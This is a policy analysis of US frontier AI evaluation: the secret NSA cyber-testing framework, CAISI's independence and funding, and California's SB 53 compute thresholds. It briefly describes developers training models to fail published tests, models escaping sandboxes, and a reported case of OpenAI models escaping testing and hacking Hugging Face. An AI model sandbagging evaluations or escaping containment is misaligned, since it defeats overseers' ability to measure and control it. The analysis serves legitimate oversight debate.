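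Officials went through the framework with selected companies the next day. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that officials told the companies the framework would stay private, while planning a public event to promote it later that month.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of the framework's contents, citing people briefed on the meetings. They said a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, only some government employees would have access to the model, in high-security environments with detailed logs. Officials from several agencies would take part.

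Officials also encouraged companies to share models as close as possible to public release. This should avoid the problem of unfinished versions, which affected the o1 tests in 2024, but it leaves developers less time to fix anything the testers find.

The order refers to the cyber capabilities of "AI models" and makes no exception for open ones, but the reported definition is narrower. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting them after release. GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, would fall outside it despite its strong reported hacking scores. A voluntary American scheme could do little about a Chinese model anyway. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source as saying that the scheme depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China "doesn't care about that."

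But the exclusion would also apply to an American company that planned to release an open-weight model. Testing before release is especially valuable for such a model, because the company can't recall it afterward. Sources told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that the framework could include open models in the future.

The term "state-of-the-art" creates another problem if the government takes it literally. The state of the art advances with each new release, so a model that can attack a company network might not qualify because newer models are better. A fixed capability threshold would still cover that model. The NSA's classified threshold may be fixed in this way, but outsiders can't tell how it fits with the framework's definition.

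The White House had still not published the framework when CBS News reported on it on September 10. It had not done so by October 13 either, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers, who has access to the document, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect UK AISI, which depends on developers for early access to American models. No reports by early December suggested that the White House had released the framework since then.

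By then, the administration had also reached a separate agreement with the industry, the four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it in late September, and that it relies on independent audits and internal controls. On December 3, company leaders and the chairs of the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four goals of what appears to be the same agreement. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's report that companies have until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. Those auditors could check a company's controls, but there is no indication that they will review the NSA's tests or threshold.

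### The case for secrecy

The best argument for secrecy is that test tasks lose their value once models have trained on them. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could also train its model to fail published tasks without reducing the model's general hacking ability.

Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that detailed benchmarks for offensive hacking could show malicious actors how to evaluate or improve their own systems. A good set of tasks with automatic scoring is close to what a developer needs to train a model by trial and error, as Z.ai reportedly did with GLM-5.3. The NSA may also want to test models on software flaws that nobody outside the government knows about. These would make excellent test material because no model could have read about them, but publishing them would expose everyone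 who runs the software.

Results can be sensitive as well. Criminals who read a detailed report that one model was unusually good at breaking into industrial control systems would know which product to try, and a foreign government could learn from the report what the United States considers dangerous.

These reasons do not apply equally to everything the government has kept private:

| Information | Main reason to withhold it | Cost of withholding it |
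|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and answers | Developers and attackers could train on them | Outsiders can't judge the quality of the tasks |
| Exact threshold | Developers could aim just below it | Developers can't tell whether a planned model will qualify |
| Detailed results | Attackers could see each model's strengths | Other testers can't compare their findings |
| Names of covered models | Attackers could see which models are most capable | Nobody can check that similar models get similar treatment |
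| Terms of the framework | Weak, as the order does not classify them | Companies can't decide whether to take part |

CAISI keeps PortBench's tasks private but publishes the scores and a general description of what the benchmark measures. The NSA could make a similar compromise for some of these items by describing its threshold in words, such as the ability to break into a defended company network without human help, and keeping the actual networks secret.

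Secrecy also carries a security risk. The Congressional Research Service notes that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems targets for malicious actors.

### The case against

The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't check for mistakes. Suppose the NSA used 50 equally difficult tasks and set the threshold at 50 percent. A model able to solve 55 percent of such tasks should be covered, but by chance it would score below 50 percent about one time in five. With 200 tasks, that would happen about 7 percent of the time. The NSA has expert statisticians and may use far more tasks, but nobody outside the process can confirm it.

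Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the government treats models consistently. If it published even just the names of covered models, outsiders could compare the list with public benchmark scores and ask why one model was on it when a stronger one was not. Without that check, officials can more easily treat a favored company gently or a disfavored one harshly. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts the order with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where the government uses some combination of published criteria, public comment, and records that courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually review.

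The comparison with crash tests is limited because publishing hacking tasks, unlike publishing a crash test, could help someone build a better attack system. The comparison therefore supports publishing the criteria and keeping records for later review more than publishing the tasks.

*AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticizes the order for relying on broad executive discretion and trying to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. The order also states that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government. A developer that objected to a designation would need another legal basis for a challenge, and might not be able to see the evidence against it.

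Some critics of regulation also dislike the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors, which he expected to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the previous administration's approach. The order expressly rejects licensing, so Thierer is predicting how officials will use the scheme. His prediction would be easier to judge if companies outside the briefings could read the terms. Semafor also reported industry concerns that those companies might not volunteer because they know too little about the framework.

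### Outside assessors with security clearances

Some proposals would add an independent check without making the tests public. On October 14, Johnson (2026) reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, had sent a letter urging the administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing. They also wanted agencies to test more rigorously for security threats and for models' ability to escape sandboxes (closed test environments).

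Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, published five days earlier, is more specific. Liu mainly objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the relevant expertise is in a position to catch its errors. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would choose outside assessors from the federally funded research and development centers, nonprofit or university-run organizations that do long-term work for the government. Liu's candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a center run by the nonprofit MITRE.

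These centers already have secure facilities, technical staff and contracts with the agencies involved. Their agreements restrict outside work, so the centers don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this arrangement to FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services, and accepts that the extra step would take time and money.

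The proposal guards better against influence from developers than from the government. The centers rely on federal sponsors, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors. A center might hesitate to tell an important client that its threshold was wrong. The comparison with FedRAMP is also imperfect, because FedRAMP's security requirements are public and a cloud company can read them before it applies.

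Even so, a second team of experts could rerun the tests, try better elicitation and look for faulty tasks, all without publishing anything that would help an attacker. Congress could ask for an unclassified summary of how often the assessors disagreed with the NSA, though Liu's proposal does not depend on one.

Liu would make one part of the scheme public. After consulting the NSA and CISA, NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, which would be based on the functions an organization performs. There are no public criteria now, so a hospital network or power company can't tell whether it would qualify for early access.

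## How independent the assessments are

Liu's proposal would bring outside reviewers into the NSA's secret tests. CAISI's own assessments raise a similar concern, because legislators who rely on them need to know who could have influenced the results. Developers can influence them through the access they grant, and political leaders can do so through appointments, funding and control over publication. CAISI's staff can also make honest mistakes, which other testers are likely to find only if they can repeat the work.

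### What developers control

CAISI chooses and runs its own tests, but for an unreleased American model, the developer decides which version to supply, when to supply it and how much to explain. Each decision can change the result. The early version of o1 that OpenAI supplied in 2024 had trouble using tools, which may have lowered its scores. If a developer delivers a model ten days before launch, CAISI may have time to run standard benchmarks but not to design attacks tailored to that model. Tailored attacks made a large difference in CAISI's hijacking study.

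*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. CAISI gets good terms in some respects, including access to models without safeguards, but the public descriptions of its agreements don't give a minimum testing period.

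The agreements are voluntary and developers can withdraw, so CAISI has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. There is no public evidence that it has softened a finding for this reason. But most of its findings on American models are confidential, so outsiders probably wouldn't see such evidence if it existed.

Companies also have reasons to stay. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. It apparently did so after another company reported a loophole in the models' restrictions, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). A developer may therefore affect the government's treatment of a rival as well as the testing of its own models.

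Developers have less financial influence over CAISI than over a commercial auditor, which usually depends on payment from the company it audits. In a May 2026 budget study, the think tank IFP traced CAISI's funds to Congress and to a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for federal technology projects. The study lists no fees from developers.

IFP also backs the EPIC Act, a bill that would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could support NIST's work, including CAISI's. IFP expects Congress to keep paying for the core work and the foundation to fund extras such as fellowships. But if an AI company paid for a fellow who then tested its models, CAISI would lose some of its financial independence.

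Some of CAISI's experts used to work at AI companies. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, led model alignment at OpenAI, according to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of UK AISI, once led OpenAI's governance team. Such ties are hard to avoid because few people outside the large developers have worked on the most advanced models.

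CAISI's other duties give it a conflict of interest. NIST told its advisory committee in March 2026 that the center's focus areas include supporting the adoption of American AI at home and abroad. In June, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) justified a larger budget for CAISI partly by the goal of "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". An office with that goal has a reason to make American models look good even if no developer asks it to. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to another department because Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety.

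### Budget and staff

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The loan added $10 million over two years, bringing the 2026 total to about $15 million.

| Annual amount | What it would pay for or represents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | FedScoop |
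| About $15 million | Appropriation plus half of the loan | IFP |
| $20 million | Funding in Representative Obernolte's bill | FedScoop |
| $26 million | A limited center that runs basic evaluations | IFP |
| $28 million | The administration's request for fiscal 2027 | Gates and Szakal |
| $84 million | All of CAISI's tasks under the AI Action Plan | IFP |
| About $100 million | Obernolte's own estimate of the need | FedScoop |

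ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of UK AISI's, and Transformer puts it at just over a sixth. The estimates differ mainly because ABC News counts only CAISI's $10 million appropriation, while Transformer includes the loan. Both imply that UK AISI's budget is $80 million to $90 million. Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, and UK AISI lists over 100 technical staff.

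A small budget can weaken independence even without conditions attached. Testers with little money make fewer attempts at each task and read fewer transcripts, so they depend more on what the developer tells them. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. IFP based its staffing estimates on a salary of about $195,000 and wrote that senior researchers would need higher pay.

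An administration can also use its control of the budget to punish an office that publishes unwelcome results. The 2027 request, however, would more than double CAISI's funding.

### Changes of leadership

The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the center's leader in April 2026, and the White House removed him after four days. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes his removal to his ties to Anthropic. Transformer attributes it partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, which the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted in February after the company refused to loosen safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

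It would have been reasonable to worry about Burns's ties to his former employer, because he would have overseen tests of its models and its competitors' models. But an agency can usually handle such a conflict by keeping the director out of decisions about that company. Removing him during a public dispute with the company makes the political explanation hard to dismiss.

Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced him the same month. When the May agreements with developers were announced, Fall said in a statement to Axios and other outlets that "independent, rigorous measurement science" was essential to understanding frontier AI. He resigned in July after three months. Johnson reported in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the Commerce Department gave no details of the circumstances.

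Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting director of CAISI. He had just come to NIST from Purdue University, where he was dean of engineering (NIST, 2026). The Commerce Department said in July that it might name a permanent director within weeks, but ABC News reported on November 8 that CAISI still didn't have one.

The White House has meanwhile moved closer to the center's daily work. In October, Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on November 23 that Clayton would take over Cairncross's office while the nominee, Kirsten Davies,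 sought Senate confirmation.

Clayton is also the Director of National Intelligence and the administration's AI czar. If the planned reporting line still holds, he would have authority over senior CAISI staff while leading the intelligence community, which includes the NSA. CAISI's tests and the NSA's classified ones would then be less separate than they appear.

Some people quoted by ABC News think a center closer to the president might gain prominence and money. The restrictions on Anthropic's models in June lend this view some support. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before the Commerce Department acted, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its capabilities. But Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence on the decision.

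An institute can be close to political leaders and still publish its results, as UK AISI does. Leung is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the institute publishes results on models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

No public evidence shows that an American official has changed a CAISI score. The known interventions have affected personnel and publication, including the June halt on reports. Transformer also reports that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The technical work seems to have continued through the leadership changes. CAISI released its GLM-5.2 report three days before Fall's resignation became public and its Kimi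 K3 assessment, produced with UK AISI, three days after.

### How officials described the results

Officials can also mislead readers by overstating an accurate report. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that this showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

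The first statement is fair if it refers to the best American model, since GPT-5 beat DeepSeek V3.1 on all five benchmarks shown earlier for both models. The statement isn't true of American models in general. V3.1 scored 78 percent in mathematics, compared with 67 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4, and it also beat OpenAI's gpt-oss in mathematics, science and software.

Lutnick's second statement goes well beyond the evidence. CAISI had tested models from one Chinese company, and those results can't show that foreign AI in general is dangerous. GLM-5.2 later did much better on security.

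The press release has a similar problem. It states that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but CAISI compared only one American model with DeepSeek's best. By May 2026, CAISI had found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on most of the benchmarks it compared. CAISI published that result and the one on GLM-5.2's security, although neither fit the message that American AI dominates. This is the best available evidence that its staff report what they find.

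Politics can influence what CAISI tests more easily than it can influence the results. CAISI counted how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, as the AI Action Plan had asked. The press release describes no matching test for narratives that the American government might favor, so even an accurate count could give a one-sided picture.

The assessment of Kimi K3 came out during a dispute over whether to restrict Chinese AI. Straight Arrow reports that the model's release had revived a push for restrictions inside the administration. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, argued that restrictions would mainly benefit OpenAI and Anthropic, which he called a "duopoly".

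Kimi K3's success in the simulated network attack supports concern about weakly defended systems, but it didn't fully exploit any of the browser flaws, which shows how far it trailed the leading American models. Each side could quote the result that supported its view, but citing only one would misrepresent the assessment. UK AISI was a joint author, so American officials presumably couldn't have rewritten the text on their own.

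### What others can check

CAISI's independence matters less when someone else can repeat its tests. UK AISI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, are useful comparisons.

CAISI's July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 gives scores, error margins, token budgets and the model version, so an outside laboratory could rerun the public benchmarks. But it doesn't state how many times CAISI ran ExploitBench, and outsiders can't inspect the private PortBench tasks. They also can't exactly reproduce the American models' scores, because the public versions have filters that CAISI had switched off.

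UK AISI's study of open-weight models from the same month has similar limits but discloses more about how much the results depend on the set-up. It gives the number of attempts at each short task and reports that each open-weight model still matched the same closed models when the testers raised the token limit twentyfold. CAISI's report describes checks that the model was working properly, but no comparable test of whether a higher token limit would have changed the ranking.

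METR had much deeper access for its first Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence, so outsiders can't repeat the work. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR released, which gave them control over part of what outsiders saw.

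METR also receives free access and tokens from developers, and by the usual signs it is less independent of them than CAISI is. But METR publishes work that lets the public judge whether it is willing to criticize a developer. In September 2026, it published a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, and a month later it published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report. CAISI has published no comparable assessment of an American developer's model since 2024.

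CAISI's findings are also missing from some of the developers' own documents. Transformer notes that OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none from CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer vulnerabilities, or it may have reported its findings on condition that they stay confidential, so the difference in disclosure doesn't show which institute tests better.

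### When access produces evidence

In September 2026, after major AI companies had promised outside evaluators access to their operations, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* examined how to make sure the results would be useful. Its distinction between access and evidence applies well to CAISI. The 40 or more evaluations CAISI had done by May 2026 show that it had access, but the public got detailed evidence from very few of them.

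Access to a model produces useful evidence only if evaluators know exactly which version they tested, choose the tests themselves, and can report bad results as well as good ones. A company could give an evaluator two weeks with an unfinished model, let it publish only approved findings, and still truthfully announce that an outsider had tested the model.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse to make private evaluators more independent. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign one to each audit. Developers that opted in would pay fees into the system. Auditors would then have less reason to fear that criticizing a developer would lose them their next contract. The memo compares this with financial auditing, where an independent board accredits the firms that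 audit public companies.

The memo exaggerates when it says AI safety claims rely "entirely" on evaluations by developers or vendors they select. CAISI's tests of Chinese models are an exception, as is much of UK AISI's work. But the description fits many commercial audits, and assigning auditors, rather than letting developers choose them, would remove a conflict of interest.

If the scheme is optional, a developer that expects a bad result can stay out. And because the clearinghouse would be a federal body, officials who couldn't rewrite an audit might still pressure the clearinghouse over which auditors to accredit.

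In their memo, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh turn to private auditors partly because they expect the courts to make federal agencies less independent. They cite two Supreme Court decisions. *Loper Bright* ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to remove members of independent commissions. CAISI has never had protection from such removals, so *Slaughter* changes little for it. The decision matters more for the Brennan Center's suggestion that Congress create and fund an independent testing authority, because a president might be able to replace the authority's leaders.

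IFP argues for a government tester because developers keep much of their knowledge secret from competitors and the market won't produce all the answers policymakers need. CAISI can combine classified and unclassified information and build weapons-related tests with the Energy and Homeland Security departments. A private auditor without security clearances might not recognize that a model's answer about a chemical weapon contained a dangerous secret.

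The argument from clearances is strong, although the federally funded research centers in Liu's proposal could meet the same need. The argument from access is weaker. METR has seen internal models and non-public evidence at four companies, and IFP itself points out that CISA, a federal agency, still lacked access to Mythos weeks after its release.

Continuity is harder to judge. A government office can run the same tests on many generations of models, and Transformer's sources say that CAISI has kept testing since the Biden administration, but its directors have had much shorter tenures. Obernolte's bill would make the center harder to abolish by writing it into law, but wouldn't by itself stop a president from replacing its director.

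The Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, would combine government and private testing. It would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, where it would license and oversee private organizations that audit models. Transformer reports that frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. Congress could require auditors to publish their main findings as a condition of the license, which would show the public more than CAISI's confidential agreements do.

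## What the assessments offer for setting or revising legal thresholds

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI that apply only to developers above a certain size. A legislature could use CAISI's results to set the threshold in such a law, and an agency could use them to argue for changing it. California requires an agency to review its thresholds every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

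### The numbers in the state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

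| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |

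The count of operations includes fine-tuning and other later training as well as the original run, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by stopping at 9 × 10^25 operations, renaming the model and continuing to train it. The definition doesn't mention distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, so it is unclear whether any of the large model's compute counts toward the small one.

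New York's RAISE Act also sets its thresholds at 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at about the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws together because all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

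CAISI's evidence played no part in the choice of 10^26, which President Biden's order used before the institute existed.

SB 53 deals with capability indirectly. A large developer's framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how the developer takes national standards into account. The law leaves the choice of thresholds to the company. According to a California Assembly summary, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A developer could adopt a CAISI benchmark or follow NIST's testing guidance in its framework without a change to the statute.

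### California's annual review

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published by Public.Law, requires the California Department of Technology to assess recent evidence each year and recommend to the Legislature whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department can't change the numerical thresholds itself.

The department doesn't appear to have published its first report as of early December 2026, so we can't yet know whether it will cite CAISI. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that the 2026 legislative session is over, so any resulting amendment would probably have to wait until 2027.

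CAISI's work could enter the review as recent evidence, as scientific literature, or as input from a government body, since the department has to consider all three. But the statute also lists qualities that a good definition should have, and most of them favor a definition based on compute.

| What the department must consider | Training compute | A CAISI capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds in federal rules and international standards | Public figures exist for comparison | The federal cyber threshold is classified |
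| Whether developers can know early that the law covers them | Yes, from their training plans | No, testers need a working model |
| Simplicity | One number, with some counting rules | Depends on tasks, budgets and weights |
| Whether outsiders can check it | Rarely for closed models | Partly, and best for open-weight models |

The department must align its recommendation with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53. Executive Order 14409 probably doesn't trigger this duty, because it is neither a statute nor an agency regulation. Even if it did, California would struggle to copy the order's threshold because the state can't see it.

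In its review, the department is supposed to keep the definition of "frontier model" matched to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which is a narrower aim than finding dangerous models. This standard is relative, and CAISI's combined scale suits it fairly well. CAISI already uses the scale to identify each country's frontier models, and the department could check whether each one used more than 10^26 operations.

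An open-weight model six months behind the leaders would not be at the frontier in this sense, however good it was at hacking. The Legislature anticipated this problem and wrote in the statute's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

The review also leaves out the definition of a "critical safety incident", which caused the most trouble in 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI asked for a stronger law after its own models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face. SB 53 did not cover the hack, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, and the law's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, called the narrower law a mistake. The statute's definition suggests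 why the hack was not covered, since it generally requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Lowering the compute threshold would not change that definition, and the department has no duty to review it.

CAISI may be able to affect California law more directly through incident reporting. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer could then choose to follow that document instead, and would violate SB 53 if it failed to meet the document's standards. If CAISI's advice on incidents included suitable reporting standards, it could gain legal force this way, even though CAISI can't bind anyone itself.

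### The missing compute figures

To judge whether 10^26 is the right threshold, the department would need to plot capability against training compute for many models. Of these two measures, CAISI supplies only capability. Its reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 give scores, token budgets and cost or hardware details, but not any model's training compute.

SB 53 requires developers to publish a model's release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, but not the number of operations used to train it, which determines whether the law applies.

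One CAISI report bears on the revenue threshold because it notes that Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, had $105 million in revenue in 2025 and had doubled its annual revenue every year since 2022. At that rate, Z.ai would earn about $420 million in 2027 and $840 million in 2028, and would first meet California's definition of a large developer in 2029. Until then, it would have only the lighter duties even if it trained a model with far more than 10^26 operations, assuming California could apply its law to a Beijing company at all. Revenue is a poor measure of what a company's models can do, though it is a reasonable guide to whether the company can afford to comply.

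### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer gave the clearest public evidence so far that a threshold of 10^26 training operations may be too high to keep up with frontier models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high.

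Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes training after the first stage, which SB 53 also counts, according to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform*. But Anthropic didn't say which models were below the threshold, or whether it had added an earlier model's training to the total for a model built on it, as the statute does. If a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 5 × 10^25 to turn it into a successor, the successor's legal total is 1.1 × 10^26.

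Anthropic would remain a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the 10^26 threshold, but most of SB 53's duties apply model by model. It would not have to publish a transparency report for a Claude model below the threshold. If that model caused a critical safety incident, the law would encourage Anthropic to report it but not require it. Anthropic can publish the same information voluntarily, but another developer could lawfully disclose less.

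In the statement, Anthropic is describing its own models, and it has an interest in how lawmakers regulate them. But the statement is specific, and a false one would be risky because SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and a regulator might one day ask for the training records. The statement is more useful for the California review than any CAISI score published so far, because in it Anthropic says whether some frontier models are above or below the legal threshold.

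Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies pace their work partly by a different measure, called pretraining loss. This measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training:

loss = −average of ln(p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A loss of 1.8 corresponds to a perplexity of e^1.8, or about 6, which means the model was as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. Better models have lower losses.

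Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in training methods. But Kaplan points out that it isn't affected by reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A threshold based on loss would therefore miss improvements like those Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3, which came entirely from further training. Developers can forecast loss but can't measure it until the first stage of training is under way. A law would also have to specify the test text for the figures to be comparable.

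### Three models and a line at 10^26

Outside estimates can supply the missing compute figures, but they are quite uncertain. In the LessWrong discussion, commenter Vladimir Nesov revised an earlier guess about Anthropic's Opus 4 models in light of Kaplan's article. Both guesses fit the usual formula for training compute, 6 × N × D.

The earlier guess was 650 billion parameters in use at a time and 120 tokens of training data for each of them, or 78 trillion tokens:

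6 × (650 × 10^9) × (78 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26

The new one was 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each, or 27 trillion:

6 × (450 × 10^9) × (27 × 10^12) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25

Changing two assumptions that outsiders cannot check cut the compute estimate by three quarters, moving the models from well above the legal threshold to below it. The models would be above the threshold again if later training used more than about 37 percent as much compute as the first stage.

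Nesov supposed a figure of 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5, and he thought that the Mythos and Fable models had probably used more than 10^26. The table below applies the Fable figure to Mythos Preview, which is a further assumption. The last column allows for a fourfold error in either direction, because the Opus guess changed by that much. The scores are CAISI's results on the CTF-Archive hacking challenges.

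| Model | CTF-Archive score | Approximate 95% range | Guess at training compute | Range if the guess is off by a factor of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 46% | 40–52% | 7 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 |
| Opus 4.8 | 48% | 42–54% | 7 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 |
| Mythos Preview | 66% | 60–71% | 3 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^27 |

The capability results in this table are fairly reliable. Mythos Preview leads Opus 4.8 by 17 points, about four times the standard error of the difference, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap on challenges of this kind. The two Opus models' scores are too close to rank them.

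The compute ranges in the table are too wide to establish which of the three models SB 53 covers, because all of them include 10^26. If the central guesses are right, the threshold separates the model that is best at hacking from the other two, as a legislator would want. But a threshold of 8 × 10^25 or 2.5 × 10^26 would separate them equally well, so these data give no reason to prefer 10^26 to either.

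Three models from one company are also a very small sample. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent on the same test, higher than Mythos Preview. If OpenAI trained it with less than 10^26 operations, the apparent pattern disappears. An older, inefficiently trained model could also break the pattern by using more compute than Opus 4.8 and scoring lower.

Open-weight models offer better data, because their size is public. A reviser often needs to know only which side of the line a model is on, and that can be much easier to establish than the exact figure. Suppose a model uses 50 billion parameters for each token. To reach 10^26 operations in its first stage of training, it would need

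10^26 ÷ (6 × 50 × 10^9) ≈ 330 trillion tokens

which is about 12 times as much data as Nesov now guesses for Opus. A reviser could be fairly confident that such a model was below the line without knowing exactly how much data its developer used. The compute for later training is harder to infer from the files, so some doubt would remain.

CAISI could make this comparison much easier by including a compute range in each report. For closed models, it could ask developers to choose a broad band, such as below 3 × 10^25, between that and 10^26, or above 10^26. A band would reveal little about how a company trains its models but would be enough to show whether strong models were appearing below the threshold.

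### Why a legislature might keep compute anyway

The main advantage of compute as a threshold is that developers know it before training. SB 53 covers a developer that has started a training run and intends to use more than 10^26 operations, so its rules on safety frameworks and internal use can take effect before release. Under a capability threshold, a developer might use a model internally for months before any duties began.

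The amount of compute used to train a model is also hard to dispute when a regulator can see the records. Two auditors with the same training logs should get nearly the same number, apart from questions such as how to treat distillation, while two teams testing a model's hacking skill may get different results.

The argument is weaker for anyone without the logs. Public estimates of Claude's compute were usually too high, which shows how little outsiders could verify. If California wants a definition that others can check, as the statute's criteria suggest, it would help to require developers to report their compute, at least confidentially.

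Nesov's reply to the forum's more pessimistic readers offers some further support for compute thresholds. In his view, the compute needed for the more dangerous capabilities is what matters. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a developer would still need about 10^26 to match it. The threshold might still barely cover new, equally capable models, but another similar gain in efficiency would put them well below it.

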